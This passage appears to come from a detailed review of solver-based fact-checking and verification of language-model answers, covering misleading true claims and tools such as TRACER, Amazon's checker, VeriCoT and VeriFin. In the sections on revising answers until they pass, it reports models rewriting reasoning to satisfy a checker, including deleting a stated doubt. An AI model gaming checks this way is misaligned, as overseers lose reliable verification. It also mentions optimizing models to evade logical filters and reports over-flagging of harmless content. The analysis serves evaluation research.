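It is harder to say how many readers would be misled. Linguists call the step from "if" to "only if" conditional perfection. Chan and colleagues write that people make it routinely, but specialists qualify this claim. In an example from Cariani and Rips, in *Experimenting with (Conditional) Perfection*, a student hears that she will pass the class if she turns in her final paper. She can infer that she won't pass otherwise, but only in the right context. Evcen, Bale and Barner write that the question under discussion and what the speaker knows both influence the inference. Cariani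 and Rips tested whether the question triggers it and found no evidence that it does, although their results did suggest that people treat the stated condition as the only one. So a checker can't predict how readers will interpret an "if" sentence from its form alone.

In standard modal logic, the logic of "possible" and "necessary", every fact is also possible, but people hear doubt in "it is possible that". Participants in a study that Johnson-Laird and Ragni cite tended to accept that if Trump may win, he may also not win. Logicians can't just add this inference as a rule, because it would lead to a contradiction. "It is certainly snowing" implies "it is possibly snowing", which under the new rule would imply "it is possibly not snowing", contradicting the first statement.

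A translator could avoid the problem by writing "possible" as "possible but not certain". The tariff claim would then correctly fail. A translator can add any implied meaning to the formula this way, but someone has to decide for each sentence whether the speaker meant it, and a wrong decision makes the checker reject honest claims.

### How often people make such claims

Three of the five examples hold up (those with "or", with interest rates and with "possible"), but Chan and colleagues report no experiment and no count of how often real claims take these forms. For "or" they link to a US Federal Reserve press conference and to BBC news reports, which show only that the word is common in the news. In one report, a fire may have spread through a plane and caused an explosion, or the plane may have caught fire after hitting something on the ground. The wording suggests that nobody yet knew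 which was right, and if so, the "or" is accurate and misleads no one.

The general argument doesn't depend on these forms. Much simpler sentences can be true and misleading, and fact-checkers deal with those all the time.

### Omitted context and selective figures

*Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a politician who reduced the national debt by 15% after it had risen by 20% earlier in the same term. If the debt started at 100, it rose to 120 and then fell to 102. The politician's figure is correct, but the debt is 2% higher than when the term began.

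*The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025), from which Chan and colleagues take their definition of "misleading", gives another example: "Under the Obama economy, utility bills are higher." Bills did go up, but electricity prices had risen faster under President Bush, which weakens the suggestion that Obama's policies were to blame.

Adding the missing context to a solver's database wouldn't help unless the checker also tested the implied claim about blame. In classical logic, extra premises never undo a proof, so the claim about utility bills would still pass even if the database included the figures for the Bush years.

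PolitiFact's top rating, "True", requires a claim to be complete as well as accurate. "Mostly True" and "Half True" are for claims that leave out context, though PolitiFact also describes "Half True" claims as only partially accurate. Tang and colleagues combined these two ratings into one category, half-truths, and the three lowest into another, false claims. Of the 14,994 claims in their dataset, 1,509 were true, 5,165 were half-truths and 8,320 were false. Half-truths therefore made up more than three quarters of the claims not classed as false. A checker that reported only whether a claim is literally supported would often disagree with PolitiFact's verdict.

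Yi (2026), in *RCMN*, looked at how messages mislead. The dataset contains 2,216 messages from 2019 to 2025 that professional fact-checkers had investigated, almost half of them at PolitiFact. A language model proposed labels based on the fact-checkers' articles and people verified them. For the 2,052 messages with an identified main mechanism, the shares were:

| Main mechanism | Share |
|---|---|
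| Unsupported inference | 24.8% |
| Exaggeration or distorted numbers | 22.8% |
| Omission or selective presentation | 17.6% |
| Fabrication or alteration | 16.1% |
| Real material in the wrong context | 11.2% |
| Misattribution | 7.5% |

Fabrications, misattributions and most exaggerations are literally false, so a logical check with the right premises could catch them. Unsupported inference and omission, which make up 42% of the total, can mislead even when every stated fact is correct. One such message accurately reported changes in a poverty measure but left out the pandemic and the temporary relief programmes that went with it. Donald Trump's supporters could read those changes as proof that his policies reduced poverty and Biden's increased it.

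These shares come from messages that fact-checkers chose to investigate, which are more suspicious than ordinary speech. Yi's categories also don't separate claims containing "or", "if" or "possible", so they can't show how common Chan and colleagues' patterns are.

### How well models detect them

For *The Missing Parts*, Tang and colleagues built a system called TRACER, which takes a fact-checker's verdict and reconsiders it. It works in four steps:

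1. A classifier separates the evidence that the claim already mentions from the evidence that it leaves out.
2. A language model infers the conclusion that the speaker wants people to draw, for example that Obama's policies made bills higher.
3. The model lists assumptions behind that conclusion and judges, for each, whether the conclusion would become less plausible if the assumption were false.
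4. The system looks for omitted evidence that bears on the important assumptions, and a model revises the verdict if the evidence undermines the conclusion.

The table gives the results for half-truths on 2,000 claims from 2020 to 2025, of which 406 were half-truths. HiSS is a fact-checker that splits a claim into sub-claims and verifies them one by one.

| System | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
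| ProgramFC | 18.2% | 6.9% | 10.0 |
| HiSS | 53.7% | 37.9% | 44.4 |
| HiSS with TRACER | 55.3% | 66.8% | 60.5 |
| Step-by-step prompt | 45.0% | 63.8% | 52.8 |
| Step-by-step prompt with TRACER | 48.5% | 79.3% | 60.2 |

ProgramFC, the closest of these to a logical checker, found about 28 of the 406 half-truths. Its original design returns only "true" or "false", so it probably had little chance of finding many. HiSS also missed many half-truths that the plain prompt caught. The two used different models, so the comparison is rough, but it fits Kekatos and colleagues' concern that splitting a claim may lose what the whole implies, even when the split preserves the claim's truth. For example, when a checker separates John's fight from his decision, the implied order of events is lost.

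TRACER helped both methods. Adding only the inferred conclusion, without the assumptions, already raised HiSS's F1 from 44.4 to 50.9. The final precision was still low, as about half of the claims the systems called half-truths had another rating.

The evidence in this test came from PolitiFact's own articles, where a journalist had already found the missing context. *Debating the Unspoken* tried a harder version, where the system had to search about 42,000 documents for evidence. One model plays a politician who defends the claim, another plays a scientist who looks for what is missing, and a third judges the debate. With GPT-4o-mini in all the roles, the debate scored an F1 of 56.5 on half-truths, against 41.5 for the same setup without a debate. On AVeriTeC, another dataset of real claims, the F1 fell to 23.8, although the system's overall accuracy was 74%. AVeriTeC has a single label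 for cherry-picked claims and claims with conflicting evidence, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, a good result on PolitiFact's claims doesn't carry over to every dataset.

Models can also wrongly flag harmless content as misleading. *What's Left Unsaid?* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell when an accurate headline and photo give a different impression from the full article. Qwen3-VL-8B caught 42% of the misleading previews and wrongly flagged 5% of the harmless ones. The version that reasons before answering caught 71% but wrongly flagged 32%. With the much larger 235B model, both versions caught 76%, but reasoning raised wrong flags from 4% to 19%. Li and colleagues observe that the reasoning models tend to exaggerate small, harmless differences. After further training on examples that compared the two impressions, the small model caught 88% and wrongly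 flagged 16%.

All these systems use older or smaller models. Yi tested newer ones, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both released in 2026. The models received each message with a short description of its context but without the fact-checkers' evidence. When they described what readers would conclude, between 84% and 97% of their answers fully matched the reference, with Claude Fable 5 at the top. They were much worse at naming the mechanism. Claude Fable 5 had the best macro-F1, 0.52, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 0.38. This makes sense because a model can guess from the message what readers will conclude, but it needs the evidence to know what the message leaves out.

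The models also did badly at recognizing messages that were *not* misleading. Claude Fable 5's F1 for these was 0.39, and the other four models scored below 0.2. There were only 63 such messages, so a fairly small number of false alarms can lower the score a lot. Yi acknowledges that the dataset can't show how well models would separate misleading messages from ordinary ones.

True statements can also mislead the models themselves. *MisleadQA* (2026) tested six open-weight models by showing them a true statement that didn't apply to the question they then had to answer. They often wrongly answered questions they otherwise got right, even when they could recognize separately that the statement didn't apply. False statements misled them more. Telling the models to rely on the context reduced the errors, but mainly because they declined to answer more often. The test didn't include larger commercial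 models or models that reason before answering, which may do better.

### Checking what readers would infer

As a remedy, Chan and colleagues propose claim expansion, which has a language model predict what readers will infer from a claim, something models seem to do well. The model lists several conclusions readers would probably draw, including ones that don't logically follow. The solver then tests each conclusion against the verified premises. The claim's score is the share of conclusions that the solver can derive.

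Take the claim that tariffs for France will go up 10% if interest rates do not fall. The only premise is still that the tariffs will go up. A model might list four inferences:

| Inference | Derivable? |
|---|---|
| Tariffs for France may go up 10%. | Yes |
| They will go up 10% if interest rates stay the same. | Yes |
| They will go up 10% if interest rates rise. | Yes |
| They will not go up 10% if interest rates fall. | No |

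Three of the four are derivable, so the score is 0.75. The claim would have passed an ordinary check without qualification, but an editor who sees the lower score knows to take another look.

The score itself means little because it depends on how many harmless consequences the model lists. Six more would have raised it to 0.9, although the claim would mislead people just as much. An average can hide the one false inference that is the whole point of a claim, so an editor would learn more from the list of consequences than from the score.

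The material conditional is again a problem. Suppose the database has a second premise, that interest rates will not fall. The "if" part of the last inference is then false, so the solver can derive the inference and the score rises to 1. Readers would still wrongly believe that a rate cut would have prevented the tariffs.

When a claim misleads by omitting context, the original premises don't give the solver enough information. The solver can't test whether Obama's policies raised utility bills unless somebody looks up what happened under other presidents. TRACER's approach could fill this gap, since it compares the implied conclusion with evidence that the claim left out. Chan and colleagues' proposal leaves the search for that evidence to the rest of the pipeline.

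They do recognize that the model may also invent inferences no reader would draw, or draw prejudiced ones about minorities. They suggest asking it how confident it is in each inference and giving less weight to the doubtful ones. They also warn against training these models to follow formal logic strictly, because this could make them worse at predicting how people think. Yi's results are somewhat reassuring on this point, since the newest models in that test are strong reasoners and predicted readers' conclusions very well.

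### The trouble with "possibly not"

Part of the paper conflicts with this remedy. Chan and colleagues consider a database containing the premise that the Federal Reserve may raise interest rates by 0.5%. They write that a checker should not reject the claim that the Fed may *not* raise them by 0.5%, because people find this inference natural and acceptable.

Suppose someone makes the original claim, that the Federal Reserve may raise rates by 0.5%, which repeats the premise from the verified database word for word. The model lists two inferences, that the rise may happen and that it may not. The solver can derive only the first, so the claim scores 0.5, even though the paper proposing this remedy describes the second inference as acceptable.

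The same inference is misleading in the tariff example, where the rise is already settled. Claim expansion can't distinguish the two cases, because "possibly not" doesn't follow from the premises in either. In standard modal logic, "possibly not" doesn't contradict the fact that tariffs will go up, since something that happens could still have been avoidable.

A partial fix would be to record settled facts as certain and deduct points only for inferences that the premises contradict. "Tariffs may not go up" would then lose points and "the Federal Reserve may not raise rates" wouldn't. But the claim about France "or some other European countries" would lose no points for mentioning the other countries, because the premise neither confirms nor rules out a tariff on them. Whoever builds the checker has to choose between penalizing ordinary speech and letting some unsupported suggestions through.

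The conflict comes from using strict logic to judge inferences that a model listed because people don't reason by strict logic. The same strictness led solvers to reject statements about contracts that most lawyers would accept.

### Three objections

Chan and colleagues answer three objections. One is that a checker could keep logical soundness and add a second criterion. They reply that both ways of combining the criteria fail. If a claim must meet both, the checker will reject acceptable claims that don't strictly follow, like the one about the Federal Reserve. If meeting either is enough, it will accept the misleading tariff claims.

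This is right about a checker that gives only a yes-or-no verdict, but a checker can both mark a claim as literally supported and warn that it may mislead. Their own remedy is a second criterion like this, expressed as a score.

For the tariff patterns, the warning might not need a language model. The solver could remove part of the claim and test what is left. If the database proves that tariffs for France will go up, then "or some other European countries" and "if interest rates do not fall" are unnecessary, and a speaker who knew the facts would have left them out. Johnson-Laird and Ragni mention that people similarly don't usually draw conclusions that contain less information than their premises. Nobody seems to have tried such a test on real claims, and it would not detect omitted context.

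Another objection is that people who spread misinformation don't bother with compound claims, because a blunt assertion is more persuasive. Chan and colleagues answer that language models can produce misinformation in bulk, and that somebody could optimize them to get past a logical filter. This is plausible, though they give no example. Such optimization would probably also favor selective true facts, which pass the filter and sound more natural than an odd "or". A better answer is that simple claims can mislead too, such as "Utility bills are higher", which contains no "or" or "if".

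A checker could show users the proof and let them decide, but Chan and colleagues doubt that many users would read it or notice what is misleading about the claim. Users who asked a language model to read the proof for them would again depend on a model's judgement.

They are probably right about the general public. An editor could get more out of a proof, at least for some claims. The proof that tariffs will go up if interest rates don't fall doesn't use interest rates, and a careful reader may notice that. But a proof doesn't help even a careful reader notice omitted context, because it contains only the premises it uses. The proof that utility bills rose under Obama would look the same whatever had happened to bills under Bush.

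### What a check of literal support is good for

Kekatos and colleagues accept the criticism as "a real boundary" on what formal methods can do, but say it is weaker for arithmetic claims than for rhetorical ones. Their example is VeriFin, which uses a solver to check financial claims against filed data. In a test with 600 incorrect claims, VeriFin accepted none, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

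The politician's claim of a 15% reduction in the debt is arithmetically correct, but the choice of dates makes it misleading. A solver could help expose that choice. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using one to find the conditions under which a claim about falling inflation is true. A similar search on the debt claim would show that the debt fell 15% from its peak to the end of the term, but did not fall over the term as a whole. The reader would still have to judge which period matters.

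Checking whether a claim is literally supported is also useful in itself. A claim that fails the check has a problem whatever readers infer from it, and an editor who knows the stated facts are right can concentrate on what is missing. In many uses, such as telling a customer how large a refund is, the literal content is most of what matters.

The wording of the result matters because people expect a fact-checker to mention any serious problem. They will read a bare "Valid" or a green tick as a sign that the claim is fair as well as true. A more accurate label for the claim about utility bills would be "The listed sources support this statement as worded. We did not check for missing context."

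## How many errors the checks remove

No proof covers every step from the source to the reader, so only experiments can show how often approved answers are correct. Their results include several percentages, and a checker can do very well on one and very badly on another.

### What each measure counts

Bayless and colleagues tested Amazon's checker on ConditionalQA-logic, a set of 522 question-answer pairs about policy documents. The answer is correct in 349 pairs. Most of the other 173 are correct answers that the researchers made incorrect, for instance by turning a "yes" into a "no" (103 pairs) or by removing a necessary condition (52 pairs). Fourteen questions have no answer in the document. A language model wrote the rules for each document, and nobody reviewed them. Only a "Valid" finding counted as an approval.

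The published counts add up to 1,566 decisions, which is consistent with three per pair. The checker approved 163 correct answers and 13 wrong ones. The table shows each measure calculated from the counts, along with the same measures for two imaginary checkers that ignore the answer.

| Measure | What it divides | Amazon's checker | Rejects everything | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
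| Soundness score | 1 − false approvals / all decisions | 1 − 13/1,566 = 99.2% | 100% | 66.9% |
| False-approval rate | false approvals / wrong answers | 13/519 = 2.5% | 0% | 100% |
| Precision | correct approvals / all approvals | 163/176 = 92.6% | undefined | 66.9% |
| Recall | correct approvals / correct answers | 163/1,047 = 15.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy | right decisions / all decisions | 669/1,566 = 42.7% | 33.1% | 66.9% |

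Two thirds of the answers were correct before checking, so a checker that approves every answer is more accurate than Amazon's. A perfect soundness score is also possible without telling right answers from wrong ones, since a checker gets one by rejecting everything.

Amazon's checker had a soundness score of 99.2%. If it had picked its 176 approvals at random, about 58 would have been wrong, and it would still have scored 96.3%. The checker clearly did better than chance, but the difference of about three points is smaller than "99.2%" suggests. Bayless and colleagues use "near-zero false positive rate" to describe the 2.5% of wrong answers that the checker approved. For someone looking at an approved answer, the more relevant figure is that 7.4% of approvals, or about one in 14, were wrong.

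### Solver against judges

The usual alternative to a solver is a language model acting as a judge, which reads the document and decides whether the answer is right. Bayless and colleagues ran several such judges and other checkers on the same pairs:

| Checker | Soundness score | Precision | Recall | Correct approvals | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all three translations agree | 99.2% | 92.6% | 15.6% | 163 | 13 |
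| Amazon, two of three agree | 98.7% | 91.0% | 20.3% | 213 | 21 |
| Amazon, one translation | 98.6% | 93.8% | 31.7% | 332 | 22 |
| Three judges, all agree | 98.3% | 92.1% | 29.0% | 304 | 26 |
| Three judges with Amazon's rules, no document | 98.9% | 93.5% | 24.7% | 259 | 18 |
| One judge | 94.8% | 87.4% | 53.5% | 560 | 81 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 95.0% | 90.5% | 71.3% | 746 | 78 |
| Logic-LM | 97.4% | 84.0% | 20.2% | 212 | 40 |

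At its strictest setting, Amazon's checker made 13 false approvals, against 26 for the three agreeing judges. It also made about half as many correct approvals, so its approvals were hardly more reliable (92.6% were correct, against 92.1% for the judges). The difference in false approvals is itself uncertain because each pair received three decisions. If those decisions usually matched, the false approvals could involve as few as five pairs for the checker and nine for the judges.

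The row in which the judges received Amazon's rules keeps the formalization but removes the solver. These judges had slightly higher precision than Amazon's strictest setting and considerably higher recall. Much of the checker's caution may therefore come from the rules, which leave out whatever the translating model failed to capture. The solver still has the advantage of returning a proof that others can repeat, which these percentages don't measure. Logic-LM also uses a solver, but 16% of its approvals were wrong.

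SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with the model's other answers to the same question, approved more than four times as many correct answers as Amazon's strictest setting. It also approved six times as many incorrect ones, so its precision was slightly lower. Bayless and colleagues consider any method below 99% soundness unsuitable where assurance is critical. They chose that threshold themselves, though putting soundness first may be right for a bank.

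The single judge was Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025. Newer models would probably be better at both judging and translating, so the comparison is weak evidence about which approach works better now.

### What to believe after "Valid"

In this test, 66.9% of all answers were correct. Among those the checker found "Valid", 92.6% were correct. The checker withheld the other 1,390 answers, but 884 of them (63.6%) were correct, so a failed check gave almost no reason to distrust an answer.

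At these rates, a company that checks 1,000 answers gets about 112 approvals, of which 8 are wrong. A person or another system has to deal with the other 888 answers, about 565 of which are correct.

The chance that an approved answer is correct depends on how often the chatbot is right to begin with. Amazon's checker returned "Valid" for 15.6% of correct answers and 2.5% of wrong ones, so a "Valid" finding multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 15.6/2.5, or about 6.2. If the chatbot is right nine times out of ten, the odds that an answer is correct are 9 to 1 before the check and about 56 to 1 after a "Valid" finding.

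| Correct before the check | Correct after "Valid" | Correct after any other finding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86% | 46% |
| 66.9% (as in the test) | 92.6% | 63.6% |
| 90% | 98.2% | 88.6% |

This calculation assumes that the checker catches a real chatbot's mistakes as often as it caught the planted ones. The planted mistakes, such as a removed condition or a reversed "yes", were fairly clear-cut, and real ones may be less so.

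AWS also warns in its documentation that "Valid" applies only to the parts of the text that the policy's variables capture. Its example is a student who writes, "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note." If the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine, the checker may still return "Valid".

### What the extra translations bought

When all three models had to agree, redundant translation cut false approvals from 22 to 13 and correct approvals from 332 to 163.

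Discarding half of the original approvals at random would have left about 11 false approvals and 166 correct ones. On these numbers, agreement between the translators was no better than random selection at identifying reliable approvals. Precision fell slightly, from 93.8% to 92.6%, while the soundness score rose from 98.6% to 99.2% because the checker approved less often.

The test produced too few false approvals to rule out a modest benefit, but there are two plausible reasons the benefit might be small. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, which then go unnoticed. Correct translations can also differ in harmless ways, such as which of two overlapping variables they use, and every such difference prevents an approval.

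### The advertised 99%

AWS has advertised the checker with a much simpler number. The preview announcement, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks* (2024), offered "a verifiable proof" that a response is accurate but gave no percentage. At the general release in August 2025, AWS wrote that the checks deliver "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The launch post, *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025), calls this "verification accuracy". AWS repeated the claim that November in *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) and in June 2026 in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026).

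Byron Cook, an Amazon vice president and one of the paper's authors, also used the figure in an interview, saying the checker "can verify accuracy by up to 99%" (Werner, 2026).

None of these texts gives a dataset or formula for the advertised figure. In the published test, accuracy in the ordinary sense was 42.7%, and recall, which "detecting correct responses" seems to describe, was 15.6%. Only the soundness score was near 99%, so the advertised figure may be a soundness score under another name. It may instead come from a different test, since "up to" could refer to the best result on any test.

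The published test does not show that 99 of 100 approvals are right, or that the checker recognizes 99 of 100 correct answers. A customer could easily take "99% accuracy" to mean either.

### After people review the rules

The ConditionalQA-logic test used rules that nobody had corrected, although Amazon recommends human review. Bayless and colleagues measured the effect of such a review using Ryanair's refund policy. They used 62 test cases, 44 correct and 18 incorrect. Some were sentences copied from the policy, and others came from a language model or from three people.

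| Rules | Correct approvals (of 44) | False approvals (of 18) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As the model wrote them | 11 | 2 | 84.6% | 25.0% |
| After human review | 20 | 0 | 100% | 45.5% |

The paper gives the false-approval rate before the review as 8.7%, but two out of 18 is 11.1%.

The improvement in recall is fairly convincing. The reviewers repaired conflicts like the one over refused boarding, added variables that the model had left out, and settled open questions, such as whether a death on the day of travel should be treated the same as a death before it. But even after several hours of expert work, the checker did not approve more than half of the correct answers.

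The fall from two false approvals to none is much weaker evidence. If the checker's underlying false-approval rate after the review were 15%, it would still have about a 5% chance of approving none of the 18 wrong answers, because 0.85¹⁸ is about 0.05. A rate of up to about 15% is therefore compatible with the result by the usual 95% standard.

The reviewers had also run some of the tests while correcting the rules, and only about a third of the tests were new to the finished version. If that third contained six of the wrong answers, a perfect score on them would be compatible with a false-approval rate of up to 39%. The review probably helped, but this test falls far short of establishing "100% soundness" as a guarantee.

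### VeriCoT and less rule-like text

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT, the system that checks each step of a model's reasoning, on three kinds of question. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, wrote the reasoning and translated it into formal logic. Precision is the share of reasoning chains that passed the check and ended in the correct answer, out of all chains that passed. The row for chains that failed is derived from the other published figures.

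| | Artificial puzzles | Tax law | Biomedicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 400 | 367 | 340 |
| Chains that passed | 45.2% | 15.2% | 25.3% |
| Correct answers among chains that passed | 94.1% | 87.0% | 84.3% |
| Correct answers among chains that failed | 60.8% | 78.8% | 80.5% |
| Correct answers overall | 75.8% | 80.0% | 81.4% |

On the puzzles, passing the check is strong evidence that an answer is right. Chains that passed were 18 points more accurate than the average, a gain too large to be chance. The gain was 7 points in tax law and 3 points in biomedicine. Both of these could be chance, because only about 56 tax chains and 86 biomedical chains passed, which gives standard errors of four to five points.

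Feng and colleagues don't test why the gain shrinks, but it is probably because the two tasks produce different kinds of error. A puzzle contains every fact and rule needed to solve it, in short sentences with a small vocabulary. A model that gets one wrong has usually made a bad inference, which a solver catches. A biomedical question depends more on which findings matter and how far they apply. A model can misjudge this, state the misjudgement as a premise, and then reason validly from it, in which case the solver finds no error.

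When Feng and colleagues stopped VeriCoT from adding premises, only 3.3% of the puzzle chains passed, and all of those had correct answers. In biomedicine 2.9% passed, and 57.1% of those were correct, while in tax law only 0.6% passed, or about two chains. Almost no ordinary argument states everything it relies on, so a strict checker can approve very little until a model supplies the missing premises. But the approvals then depend on what the model adds, and in tax law two simpler checkers that passed fewer chains than VeriCoT had higher precision (92.0% and 94.1%).

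The measure is also imperfect because these answers are often yes or no, so a model can reason badly and still be right. VeriCoT is meant to reject such a chain of reasoning, but when it does, the table counts the chain as a correct answer that failed the check.

VeriCoT may be more useful for choosing training examples than for approving single answers. Feng and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on reasoning that Claude had written. Its accuracy on the puzzles stayed at about 47% after training on randomly chosen chains of reasoning, and reached 51.1% after training on chains that had passed the check. In biomedicine the difference was about one percentage point. Wrongly rejecting good reasoning is acceptable when filtering training data, but not in a customer service chatbot.

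### Financial figures

The best published results come from a much narrower task, checking numerical answers about American companies' annual reports (Hall, Shome and Eiers, 2026, *VeriFin*). Companies label each figure in these reports with its meaning, period and unit, using a machine-readable format called XBRL.

Suppose a model gives Apple's total operating expenses for 2025. VeriFin works as follows:

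1. A language model proposes which figures the answer needs and how to combine them, here research and development plus selling, general and administrative costs.
2. Ordinary software looks up the labelled figures in the filing: $34,550 million and $27,601 million. It ignores any value that the model proposed, except as a plausibility check when it has to match a figure by its name.
3. The formula must come from an approved source, such as the question itself, the filing's own record of which items add up to which totals, or a registry of standard definitions.
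4. Z3 tests whether the answer agrees with the result, $62,151 million, within the filing's rounding.

If the software can't establish a figure or a formula, VeriFin gives no verdict. Unlike the checks described so far, it treats "sat" as approval. That is safe here because the figures and the formula allow only one result, apart from rounding, so any answer consistent with them also follows from them. A pocket calculator could do this last step, so the protection lies in the rules about where the premises may come from.

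Hall and colleagues tested answers from six models on three datasets and found no false approvals in any of the 18 combinations. These are the results for answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest of the six, next to those of a language-model judge:

| Dataset | Questions | Correct answers approved | Correct answers rejected | No verdict | False approvals, VeriFin | False approvals, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
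| XBRLFiling | 600 | 560 | 37 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| FinanceBench | 67 | 34 | 6 | 20 | 0 | 9 |
| TAT-DQA | 403 | 282 | 28 | 80 | 0 | 31 |

The judge, apparently GPT-5.5 itself, approved almost every answer on the two smaller datasets. The published percentages imply that it approved 66 of the 67 answers on FinanceBench and at least 400 of the 403 on TAT-DQA. A capable model may well find its own mistake convincing when it reads it again. A judge built on a different model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did little better on TAT-DQA, where it approved 30 wrong answers.

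GPT-5.5 made only three mistakes on XBRLFiling, so answers from weaker models test the checker better. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 92 of the 600 questions wrong, and VeriFin approved none of those 92 answers. With answers from Qwen3-30B, VeriFin approved 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while the judge approved 166 correct and 87 wrong. Here the solver-based check let through fewer errors than the judge without the loss of recall seen with Amazon's checker.

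XBRLFiling is a best case, however, because Hall and colleagues built its questions from the same filing records that VeriFin uses to find its formulas. The right formula was therefore nearly always available. Of the 59 financial measures in the registry, 19 are specific to FinanceBench. TAT-DQA is the fairest of the three tests, and VeriFin gave no verdict on 20% to 38% of its questions, depending on the model. Zero errors is also stronger evidence when VeriFin approved more answers. With 560 approvals, all correct, the 95% interval for precision starts at 99.3%, but with only ten it starts at 69.2%.

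### Where the remaining errors come from

VeriFin's wrong rejections came from the preparation, not from Z3. In one case, VeriFin compared a correct answer for 2025 with figures for 2026. In another, it mistook the net value of a company's property and equipment for the gross value and subtracted depreciation again. Some other rejections were disagreements about what should count as correct.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (2026) traces each such error to its cause. Its system checks whether a model's output follows the user's instructions, with GPT-4.1 writing the constraints and a solver combining the results. It made far fewer mistakes than the methods it was compared with, but it still approved 23 outputs that broke an instruction. In all 23 cases, GPT-4.1 altered the output when it should have copied it into the checking program, and the program correctly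 approved the altered text. Having ordinary software copy the text would eliminate this kind of error. The 18 wrong rejections had more varied causes. Most came from GPT-4.1's own judgements about meaning, and one came from an instruction it had invented.

Some systems restrict logic to the part of the job it suits. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, describe software that helps a German expert witness write reports on damaged medical devices. Before the language model writes a chapter, a logical test decides whether it has enough information. One rule requires either the device's type, serial number and category, or its category, a description of the damage and the party involved. Other methods check the finished text. In 100 runs per component, the detection rates were:

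| What the component checks | Method | Invented content found | Missing content found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information supplied before writing | Logic | not applicable | 100% |
| Dates, numbers and identifiers | Pattern matching | 83% | 90% |
| Key phrases | Rules about meaning | 76% | 90% |
| Whole statements | Similarity scores | 72% | 65% |

The 100% result is real but modest, because the logic only checks whether required entries are present and never examines the sentences the model wrote. The similarity scoring missed more than a quarter of invented statements, the errors that worry fact-checkers most. The test included correct statements as controls, but Sigloch and Benzmüller give no false-alarm rate, so a high detection rate could partly result from flagging too many correct statements.

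Newer models still tend to reject correct work. *VerifierBench* (2026) had 19 of them, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8, write programs that check whether an AI agent has completed a task. These programs use no solver and the tasks aren't fact-checking, but the results are similar. Depending on the model, the programs recognized 79% to 96% of failed attempts and only 21% to 70% of successful ones. On one type of task, the checkers written by GPT-5.6 Sol blocked every attack in the test but accepted only 23% of the correct solutions. *VerifierBench* warns against judging a checker only by how many attacks it lets through.

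In Wang and colleagues' contract test, the solver also reduced false approvals for all five models but increased wrong rejections. VeriFin largely avoids this trade-off on XBRLFiling because the filings already contain the premises in formal form.

### Revising an answer until it passes

A chatbot can revise an answer that the checker rejects. Bayless and colleagues had a model use the checker's feedback to revise answers about the policies of six businesses. After three rounds, the share of "Valid" answers had risen from 10.8% to 43.9%. Most of the gain came from "Satisfiable" answers, where the feedback shows which condition is missing. For example, "You are eligible for leave" can become "You are eligible if you have more than 12 months' service." Feedback helped less with ambiguous or untranslatable answers, because the fault was usually in the policy's variables rather than in the answer.

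The same checker gave the feedback and judged the revisions, so the 43.9% is a pass rate, not a measure of correctness. A model that revises until it passes may reach a wrong answer that the checker accepts before it reaches the right one.

The 14 questions in ConditionalQA-logic that have no answer in the document give some independent evidence, because people had labelled them and any approval is a mistake. Bayless and colleagues allowed up to ten rounds of revision with each method:

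| Checker giving the feedback | Approved before revision | Approved after ten rounds | Unanswerable questions approved (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, all three translations agree | 10.5% | 23.6% | 1 |
| Three judges, all agree | 23.8% | 77.6% | 9 |
| One judge | 42.0% | 99.8% | 14 |

The single judge eventually approved almost everything, including an answer to every unanswerable question. Fourteen is a small number, but a difference this large is unlikely to be luck. This is probably the best evidence for Amazon's design, which was barely ahead of the three judges when each answer had only one attempt. Better phrasing changes a solver's verdict only if it also changes the translation.

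VeriCoT did less well. Feng and colleagues let the model rewrite each failed chain after seeing the errors. On the puzzles, the share of chains that passed rose from 45.2% to 60.1%, but overall accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.1%. The number of wrong answers that passed rose from about 11 to 24. In tax law it rose from about 7 to 13, and in biomedicine it barely changed. Accuracy in those two fields improved by less than two points. The model had mostly rewritten its reasoning into a form that VeriCoT could verify, as when it deleted a stated doubt about jurisdiction in Alice's case. Adding a language model to judge the premises made little difference.

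Hall and colleagues measured VeriFin more strictly, counting a revision as a success only if it passed the check and matched the known correct answer. On XBRLFiling, a general request to try again corrected 6.5% of Qwen3-30B's rejected answers, while feedback from the solver corrected 46.3% at the first attempt. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 23.1% and 40.5%. On FinanceBench, the general request corrected none, and feedback corrected only 9% to 50% even with three attempts. The two conditions used different sets of answers, so their results are only roughly comparable. The feedback also includes the filed figures involved and whether the answer was too high or too low, so the model has little left to do beyond arithmetic.

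### Time, money and labour

The solver is rarely the slowest part. In Sigloch and Benzmüller's system, the logical test took less than 20 milliseconds, while checking the statements in a chapter by similarity took 16.6 seconds on a desktop computer. Amazon's checker takes 5 to 15 seconds per answer, and much of that goes to three model calls. According to AWS, the delay also grows with the number of variables in the policy. The checker can't start until the answer is complete, so a chatbot that normally displays its text as it writes has to hold it back.

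AWS charges for every check, whatever the result. At the approval rate on ConditionalQA-logic, a company would pay for about nine checks per approval, and more if the chatbot revises its answers and resubmits them.

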